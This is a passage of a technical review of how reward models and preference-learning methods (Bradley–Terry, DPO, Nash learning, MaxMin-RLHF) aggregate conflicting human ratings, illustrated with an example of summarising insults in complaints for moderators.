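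Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to smaller changes in the weights. For mathematics, the weights changed by a total of 6.50 after fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scales each update by the advantage, which is the reward for an answer minus the expected reward. As the model's success rate approaches 100%, the advantage and the updates shrink towards zero. Training the model on its own answers, including the bad ones, also seems to help.

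The five tasks had no conflicting labels, and the experiment measured interference by merging separately trained models rather than by training one model on everything. The argument about shrinking updates would also be weaker for raters who disagree. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 when its label for a quoted insult matches that of a rater chosen at random from the five, and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers "harmless" matches three raters and not the other two, so its expected reward is 0.6, and the average size of the advantage stays at 0.48 however long training continues.

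### Does more data from any source help?

Driss and colleagues tested this with human and Gemini labels. When every comparison counted equally, adding 110,000 Gemini-labelled comparisons to 45,000 human-labelled ones gave no improvement over the human ones alone. With learned weights, which made some of the Gemini labels count for less, the mixture did better than the human data alone, so the Gemini labels did contain useful information.

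They also prove, for a simple linear model, that extra data cannot always make up for biased labels. The source labels in their example are correct for half of the inputs and off by a fixed amount $\delta$ for the other half, depending on an irrelevant feature. A model trained on the source and then on a small, fixed target set keeps an error of at least a constant times $\delta^2$, however large the source becomes. Choosing source examples by how well the resulting model does on the target brings the error to zero, because models trained on correctly labelled examples do better on the target. The proof assumes a search over every possible subset of a given size, which is impossible in practice.

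In a related theorem, the harm lasts even when all the source labels are correct and only the inputs differ. The model in that setting always has more features than examples, so it never has enough data to remove the harm.

More variety can also fail to help when the training budget is fixed. Zhu and colleagues increased the number of task types up to 200 without increasing total computation, and performance fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Training on 30 task types, chosen to cover many skills with little overlap or gradient conflict, worked better than training on all 200.

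Extra data is most likely to help when it follows the target's rule and covers similar inputs, and when there is enough computation to learn from it. A source with a different rule can still help if target labels are scarce, or if it supplies only a minority of the labels where the rules conflict. The company can check whether B's data helps by training its filter with and without it and testing both versions on new messages labelled by A's rule. It should score quoted insults separately, because they make up only a tenth of the messages and an improvement on the rest could hide a complete failure on them.

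## What one reward model learns from conflicting preferences

Suppose the company also wants a chatbot that summarises complaints for its moderators, and asks the five raters to compare three summaries of the same complaint. One quotes the insult in full, one paraphrases it ("he insulted her"), and one leaves it out ("they had an argument"). The three A raters want moderators to see what happened, so they rank the quote first, the paraphrase second and the omission last. The two B raters don't want the insult repeated, so they rank the paraphrase first, the omission second and the quote last.

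The company trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on unlimited comparisons, with each pair equally common. The model scores the paraphrase 0.31, the quote 0 and the omission −1.24.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first summary | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Quote against paraphrase | 60% | 42% |
| Quote against omission | 60% | 78% |
| Paraphrase against omission | 100% | 82% |

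The model scores the paraphrase highest even though three of the five raters prefer the quote to both alternatives. More data wouldn't help, because the model already has the exact shares. Only differences between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to fit three shares. Its predictions are wrong for every individual comparison, but they match each option's average win rate in the data, which is 60% for the quote and 70% for the paraphrase.

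### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's average win rate is its Borda count, a voting score named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Let $D$ be the distribution from which developers sample answers for comparison, and $P(y \succ y')$ the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Then

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

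where an answer drawn against itself counts as half a win. In an ordinary election, this amounts to giving a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. The paraphrase gets seven points, the quote six and the omission two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same pattern of votes, in which red beats blue as the group's favourite colour although three people out of five prefer blue.

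Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count whenever there is hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but that the model can't see. Here the hidden context is the rater's pool. It could also be the day of the week or the instructions the rater was following. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

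1. With unlimited data, training minimises the average loss
$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y') \ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big]$$
2. The derivative of $\ln \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$. Changing the score of one answer $y$ therefore changes the loss at the rate
$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$
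3. At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, so
$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$
4. The right-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ is the same function for every answer. Since $\sigma$ always increases, so does $f$, and an answer has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The proof assumes that the model can give each answer any score and that the loss has a minimum. The loss may have no minimum if, for example, one answer wins every comparison, because training can then keep raising that answer's score indefinitely. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't change the ranking when all answers are equally likely to be sampled.

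Halpern and colleagues trace step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to raters who follow conflicting conventions.

Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify a small difference in scores. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The paraphrase scores 0.31 points higher than the quote, so its factor is 1.4 times the quote's at $\beta = 1$ and about 21 times the quote's at $\beta = 10$. DPO, which doesn't train a reward model, favours answers in the same order.

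The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be what the company wants here, since no rater puts the paraphrase last. Critics object that it favours bland answers. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three A raters falsely ranked the paraphrase last, their first choice, the quote, would win with six points, against five for the omission and four for the paraphrase.

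### When the ranking matches average satisfaction

A natural alternative is to rank answers by average utility, meaning how much each answer is worth to the raters on average. Each rater's utility for an answer is that average plus a deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and if even a small advantage in average utility makes an answer win more than half the time. Of two answers, the one with the higher average then beats the other more than half the time, and beats any third answer at least as often as the other does.

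Raters with different tastes might nearly satisfy this condition if their tastes vary about as much for one answer as for another. Conflicting conventions usually violate it. For example, Pool B's rule lowers the value of every summary that repeats an insult and doesn't affect the others, so the deviations are neither independent nor equally large.

When the condition fails, strong preferences count for too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this by rewriting the Borda count of an answer $a$ as

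$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z\big(u(a,z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is the hidden context, $u(a,z)$ is the answer's utility in that context, and $F_z$ converts the utility into a rank: the share of all answers that are worth less. Average utility would be $\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. A rank can't exceed 1, however much the answer matters to someone.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by one point for 80% of users and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. It would lose just as many if the mention were worth 200 points to the students who need the grant. But limiting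 the influence of strong preferences can be a safeguard, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The rankings by Borda count and by average value can differ even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every comparison. Suppose 60% of raters value answer $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value answer $b$ at 3, and the other 10%, who all value $a$ at 0, value $b$ at 1. Everyone values answer $c$ at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and $a$ beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But $b$ beats $c$ with 90%, so $b$ has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for $a$.

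Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem in a simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1, and each option's average utility was equal to its number. Options below 0.8 always had that utility, while options from 0.8 upwards had double that utility half the time and zero otherwise. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. Option 1.0 has the highest average utility, but by Borda count it only ties with option 0.45.

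### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces every share $P(y \succ y')$ with 1 or 0, and the proof applies to these new values. If all answers are equally common, the reward model ranks them by how many other answers each one beats in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule.

The quote beats both other summaries by three votes to two, so it now comes first. A step that looks like routine data cleaning has changed which summary the chatbot learns to write. Copeland's rule also ignores the size of a majority, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote. The Borda count, by contrast, gives the paraphrase extra credit for its 5–0 win over the omission.

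A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. The paper finds conditions under which RLHF does rank it first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the condition as each comparison being labeled by only one rater.

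With one label per pair, every share is again 1 or 0, as after a majority vote. But the label comes from whichever rater happened to see the pair, and 40% of the time that would be a B rater. A reward model also learns from many similar complaints. If it treats them alike, 60% of the labels favor the quote over the paraphrase and 40% favor the reverse, so its ranking goes back to the Borda count.

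### Short, medium and long summaries

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the two datasets of chatbot comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use summary length to show how the Borda count can favour an answer that hardly anyone feels strongly about. Three equally large groups of raters value the summaries as follows:

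| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Within each group, raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the medium summary to the short one is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(1) + \sigma(-3) + \sigma(1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.731 + 0.047 + 0.731) \approx 0.503$$

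By symmetry, the medium summary also beats the long one with probability 0.503, while short and long tie. The medium summary therefore gets the highest score even though it has the lowest average. In each of its comparisons, two groups mildly prefer the medium summary and one strongly prefers the other summary, but a group's strong preference can't count for more than its third of the votes.

The medium summary leads by only 0.013 points, so a chatbot would treat the three lengths almost equally unless the optimisation was very strong. The margin is this small only because these raters are unpredictable. If each rater always chose the summary they valued more, the medium one would win two-thirds of its comparisons and lead by 0.69 points. Raters who apply a convention consistently are closer to this case.

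### How sampling changes the winner

The Borda count depends on $D$, the distribution of answers that raters see. Shirali and colleagues show what this means with two equally large groups and three answers:

| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 50.2% of raters prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$. But $y_1$ wins 57.5% of the time against $y_3$, while $y_2$ wins 52.0%. The more often $y_3$ appears, the more this difference raises the Borda count of $y_1$ relative to that of $y_2$. The next table gives the Borda counts when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common.

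| Share of sampled answers that are $y_3$ | Borda count of $y_1$ | Borda count of $y_2$ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | $y_2$ |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | $y_1$ |
| 33% | 0.524 | 0.507 | $y_1$ |

The result holds even with unlimited data on every pair, and no rater has changed their mind. Yet a developer could reverse the ranking without noticing by replacing the language model that writes the candidate answers. Raters could also reverse it by becoming less careful. When Shirali and colleagues sampled all three answers equally but halved every difference in value to make the choices noisier, $y_2$ came first again.

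To find out how often this matters with real opinions, they took 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then calculated the Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Moving away from equal sampling could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough to change the ranking.

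On a question about buying an electric car, for instance, equal sampling ranked the third of four options first, although it was the second or third choice of every political group. Average utility favoured "not at all likely". But the survey respondents were describing themselves and never compared the options in pairs. The figures suggest that sampling often matters when opinions are divided as they are in these surveys, but they don't measure how often it changes a chatbot's reward model.

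### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to give the same answer in several wordings, which changes the sampling without anyone intending it. In the complaint example, let $s$ be the share of sampled summaries that leave the insult out. The quote's Borda count minus the paraphrase's is

$$0.1(1-s) - 0.4s = 0.1 - 0.5s$$

so the quote comes first if $s$ is below 20% and the paraphrase if it is above. Suppose the language model writes four versions of the quote, four of the paraphrase and one omission. The omission makes up 11% of the candidates, and the quote wins. If the language model then adds two rewordings of the omission, the share rises to 27% and the paraphrase wins. Nobody's first choice was the omission, but repeating it decided between the other two.

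Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under standard training, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the reward model's scores. They also demonstrate this with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest.

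To fix this, they weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates share a weight. In a simple example, three answers sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of that answer gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, while the other answers' weights fall only slightly. With these weights, the scores for the Paris descriptions stayed roughly the same after the duplicates were added.

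The remedy depends on a numerical measure of how similar two answers are, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone has to choose that measure. By many measures, a summary that quotes an insult and one that paraphrases it would be very similar, although the dispute is about that difference. The Paris experiment used one prompt chosen to bring out the problem, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

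### When the model can't give each answer its own score

The Borda theorem assumes the model can score each answer independently. A real reward model calculates every score from the text with the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking.

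A single reward model can even reverse a unanimous preference. If each answer's score can be set independently, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues explain how this can fail when the scores depend on shared parameters. Training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons together. If the unanimous pair differs only in features that matter little elsewhere, a better fit to the other comparisons can outweigh the error on that pair. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These results prove that such cases exist, but they may be rare for a large reward model that also learns its own features.

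### How confident reward models are when people disagree

A reward model could still signal a dispute by giving both answers nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label as a separate example. They then measured the probability each model gave to the answer it favoured, on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

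| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were about as confident on pairs where raters preferred opposite answers as on pairs where raters agreed. This was true even after training on all the labels, which should in principle teach a model that some pairs are disputed. The extra labels seem mostly to have made the models less confident overall.

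Another type of reward model, which predicts HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, did only slightly better. When trained on aggregated scores, it separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. For pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, larger than for the other diverging pairs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model detected disputes using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen pair on which raters strongly diverge as more likely to be disputed than a randomly chosen pair on which they agree. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small difference in scores as the sign of a dispute.

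| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Distributional, mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distributional, five score classes | – | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. Size didn't solve the problem. Two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

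The distributional models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Predicting a mean and a variance didn't reduce accuracy. On MultiPref, the model that did this picked the answer that raters preferred 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. The best distributional model on each dataset improved on the ordinary models' AUROC by about 0.16. But an AUROC of 0.648 still means getting about a third of such comparisons wrong, so the model could help a company choose pairs for people to review but couldn't replace the review.

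### Automatic judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare chatbots or label training data. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Kind of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
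| Raters strongly diverge | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was at least as decisive on pairs that strongly divided people as on pairs they agreed on, so you can't tell from its verdicts which results people would dispute. Picking a winner isn't always a mistake when people disagree, because three out of four raters may be on the same side.

The judge also tended to take the same side. When one chatbot answered a sensitive request, the other refused, and raters disagreed about which was better, the judge preferred the answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both refused, it favoured refusals that recommended professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) and marked down those that plainly said the chatbot could not comply (22% wins, 71% losses). When a request had several possible meanings, it scored answers that covered several of them 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked the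 user to clarify 6.94.

These preferences can distort a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the ones that complied. On six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost in five of the six cases. The numbers are small and the prompts were selected for being divisive, but a chatbot whose developers had deliberately chosen to have it refuse or ask would lose points for following that policy. A company that used such a judge to label its training data would in effect add another rater with its own convention.

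## How much user satisfaction is lost, and what other rules offer

Standard preference training ranks answers by Borda count, so it can put a less satisfying answer first. The comparisons generally don't contain enough information for any algorithm to find the answer with the highest average utility.

### Two populations that produce the same data

Suppose the company asks a very large number of raters to compare the quote and the paraphrase once each, and doesn't record who they are. If raters always choose the summary they value more and 60% choose the quote, the data still don't show how strong anyone's preference is. The quote is better on average if all the preferences are equally strong, but worse if the other 40% care three times as much.

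Raters who sometimes choose against their own preference reveal more, because people with weak preferences do so more often. But one choice per person doesn't show how consistent that person is. Both of these populations follow the Bradley–Terry model:

| Population | One third of raters | Two thirds of raters | Share choosing the quote | Average advantage of the quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | value the quote 3.24 points more | value the paraphrase 1 point more | 50% | +0.41 |
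| Second | value the paraphrase 3.24 points more | value the quote 1 point more | 50% | −0.41 |

The better summary is different in each population, but in both, each comparison is like a fair coin toss, so no algorithm can tell the populations apart, however many raters the company hires.

Halpern and colleagues attribute the problem to the logistic curve that turns utilities into choices. If the probability of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with its advantage, we could calculate the average advantage from the win rate. But the logistic curve flattens as the advantage grows. An advantage of 1 raises the probability 23 percentage points above one half, and more than tripling the advantage to 3.24 only doubles that increase to 46 percentage points.

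### What it helps to know about the raters

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this impossibility and then examine how much information about raters is needed to get around it. If the company knows which pairs of judgments came from the same person, it can partly correct DPO without knowing who that person is.

DPO in effect treats a mixed population as many copies of its average member. In the earlier example with three summary lengths, the long summary was worth a third of a point more than the medium one on average. Identical raters with that preference would choose the long summary 58% of the time. The mixed population chooses it only 49.7% of the time. Shirali and colleagues add a term for the variance $V$ of the difference in utility across raters:

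$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, and $\sigma''$ measures how the logistic curve bends. For the long and medium summaries, the new term lowers the prediction from 58% to 51%, which is much closer to the true value.

Pairs of judgments from the same rater can be used to estimate $V$, because a rater's two choices are more strongly correlated when raters' preferences differ more. In a simulation, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three groups, while the corrected version favoured the options with the highest average utility. A correction stronger than the theory recommends worked better still, which is consistent with the small error that remained in the example.

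The correction can't separate the two populations in the table, though. If every rater compared the quote and the paraphrase twice, 36% of either population would choose the quote both times. A third comparison would separate them, since 31% of the first population and 26% of the second would choose the quote all three times. This assumes that raters decide afresh each time instead of remembering their earlier answer.

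Comparisons of different answers can help too. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, if utilities depend in a simple way on known features of the answers. Asking raters for the best of three answers can have a similar effect, and how long a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

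With even more information, a direct method like DPO can be consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer given enough data. Suppose one member of every group judges every pair. If group $u$ values $y_1$ by $d_u$ more than $y_2$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all groups choose } y_1)}{P(\text{all groups choose } y_2)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}$$

The unanimous judgments therefore give the total difference in utility, and so the average. For the long and medium summaries, the differences are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1. All three groups choose the long summary 6.9% of the time and the medium one 2.5% of the time, so the method correctly ranks the long summary higher. But it discards the other 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any consistent direct method of this kind must discard every item on which the groups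 disagree.

Learning only from unanimous judgments is useless for the disputed items when raters have fixed conventions, because pools A and B never agree about the quote and the paraphrase. Shirali and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3-8B with simulated raters, drawing new choices for each pair until all three groups agreed. The trained model's agreement with the true average utility rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Real raters who disagree and always repeat their answers would never reach agreement that way. A more practical option, which Shirali and colleagues also suggest, is to train a reward model for each group, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the data.

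### Measuring the loss

A method that can't find the best answer may still find a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short using distortion, an idea from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy (a rule for how often to give each answer) could achieve, divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the satisfaction they could have had.

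Gölz and colleagues put every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (It is unrelated to the optimisation strength $\beta$ in the last section.) They prove that, when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

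which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

| $\beta$ | How often a rater picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 |

The proof uses an example with one excellent answer among many mediocre ones. At $\beta = 4.6$, suppose 18.7% of users value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. In every comparison, both answers are again equally likely to be preferred, so a method can do no better than pick at random, and with many answers it will almost always miss the special one. Users then get an average of 0.081, while the special answer would have given them an average of 0.187, or 2.3 times as much.

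The bound gets worse as raters become more reliable, because occasional "wrong" choices are the only sign of how strong a preference is. A rater who applies a convention without exception has, in effect, an infinite $\beta$, and then there is no finite guarantee. The loss may still be small, but the comparisons can't rule out a large one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One method matches this limit exactly. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score per answer and works with win rates between pairs. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose answers raters prefer more often wins. The method looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

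$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Because both players have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

With the original five raters, the quote beats both other summaries, so Nash learning always produces the quote. When no summary beats both others, its output is random. Suppose 30% of raters belong to pool A, 40% to pool B, and 30% to a new pool C, whose members think moderators should see either the exact words or nothing. Pool C ranks the omission first, the quote second and the paraphrase last. The quote then beats the paraphrase with 60% of the vote, the paraphrase beats the omission with 70%, and the omission beats the quote with 70%. Nash learning produces the quote 40% of the time, the paraphrase 40% and the omission 20%. Against this mixture,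 each summary wins half the time. The drawback is that moderators would get different kinds of summary for similar complaints.

With a short list of answers, a computer can solve the game directly. Open-ended text calls for self-play:

1. Train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts how often raters prefer the first.
2. Have the language model write answers, and have an opponent, based on earlier versions of the same model, write others.
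3. Adjust the language model to raise its predicted win rate, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
4. Update the opponent and repeat.

The proof of the distortion bound is short. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of a policy, $\pi_N$ the Nash policy and $\pi_U$ the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues draw two straight lines that enclose the logistic curve over the relevant range. One has the curve's slope at zero, $L = 1/4$, and the other its average slope from 0 to $\beta$, $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent,

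$$0 \le P(\pi_N \succ \pi_U) - \tfrac12 \le \beta\big(L\,U(\pi_N) - \ell\,U(\pi_U)\big)$$

and therefore $U(\pi_U)/U(\pi_N) \le L/\ell$, which equals the lower bound above. The argument also works when the policy has to stay near a starting model. With enough data on every pair, the guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, unlike the Borda count.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the worst case, but some groups can be harmed even when the population average is good. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used the ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person, always won by the higher-rated coffee, and compared several policies across six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. For the group that did worst under Nash learning, the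 best fixed policy would have been 1.28 times as satisfying. When all four coffees were served equally often, with no learning, the corresponding ratio was 1.12. Nash learning raised average satisfaction in the population but lowered it in several groups. These ratios would probably be larger if the researchers hadn't required every policy to stay fairly close to an equal mix.

### When standard training does much worse

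Gölz and colleagues also studied RLHF with an ordinary reward model. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ and at most about $\beta^2/4$ when $\beta$ is large. If the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

In an example with $\beta = 10$, nearly everyone values the quote at 1, the paraphrase at 0.1 and the omission at 0, while a minority of 0.02% values the omission at 1 and the others at 0. The company reuses comparisons from an older chatbot that almost always quoted, so nearly every comparison involving the paraphrase or the omission is against a quote. The paraphrase wins 0.022% of its comparisons with the quote, and the omission wins 0.025% because of the minority. The reward model therefore scores the omission higher than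 the paraphrase.

That would be harmless if the new chatbot could learn to quote. But if its starting model gives quotes a tiny probability, and the limit on how far training can move it from that model keeps them rare, training will produce the omission rather than the paraphrase. The average utility is then about 0.0002, whereas the paraphrase would have given 0.1, or 500 times as much.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss isn't inherent in RLHF but comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting model writes. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a typical case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the data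 and its probability in the starting model. $B$ is about 2.3 if no answer is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, but it is enormous in the example above.

If there is no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$, so RLHF is as good as any method up to that constant. Brodkey and colleagues note that this bound grows at the same rate as Nash learning's, but that the result doesn't establish the same exact factor. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with both answers in each pair drawn independently from the starting model.

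The two papers are compatible, and together they give developers a reason to collect comparisons of answers generated by the model they are about to train. Reusing an old dataset is riskier, although *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

### Raising the worst-off group

High average utility can still leave one group with nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model is bound to fail some groups. They prove that the parameters $\phi^*$ of a reward model trained on everyone differ from the parameters $\phi_u$ that suit group $u$ by at least

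$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the raters, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. The guaranteed mismatch is greater for small groups with unusual preferences. A second theorem turns this into a gap between the trained chatbot and one built for the group alone. But any single chatbot must fall short of that standard for some group when groups want opposite things, including a chatbot trained with their own method.

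MaxMin-RLHF first infers the groups and then trains for whichever is doing worst:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
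4. Measure the chatbot's average reward under each model and find the group with the lowest.
5. Use reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, then return to step 4.

In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices and 42% of the second group's, which is worse than guessing. MaxMin's clustering put every rater in the right group by the fourth round.

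The MaxMin chatbot beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A chatbot trained with one reward model on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time, and one trained on the ten-to-one mixture won 55.1% and 45.1%. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because MaxMin also learned from equal groups. The evidence is thin because the test used 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a chatbot can easily satisfy both.

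Pools A and B want incompatible things. Suppose they value the summaries as follows:

| | Quote | Paraphrase | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A (60%) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pool B (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The rules then lead to three different chatbots:

| Rule | What the chatbot writes | Pool A | Pool B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | always the paraphrase | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
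| Nash learning | always the quote | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| MaxMin | the quote 29% of the time, otherwise the paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but here it does worse on average than the ordinary reward model, which also puts the paraphrase first. MaxMin treats the pools equally and would do so even if pool B were 1% of raters, so a cluster of careless raters would have as much influence as any other group.

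### Does MaxMin have a well-defined target?

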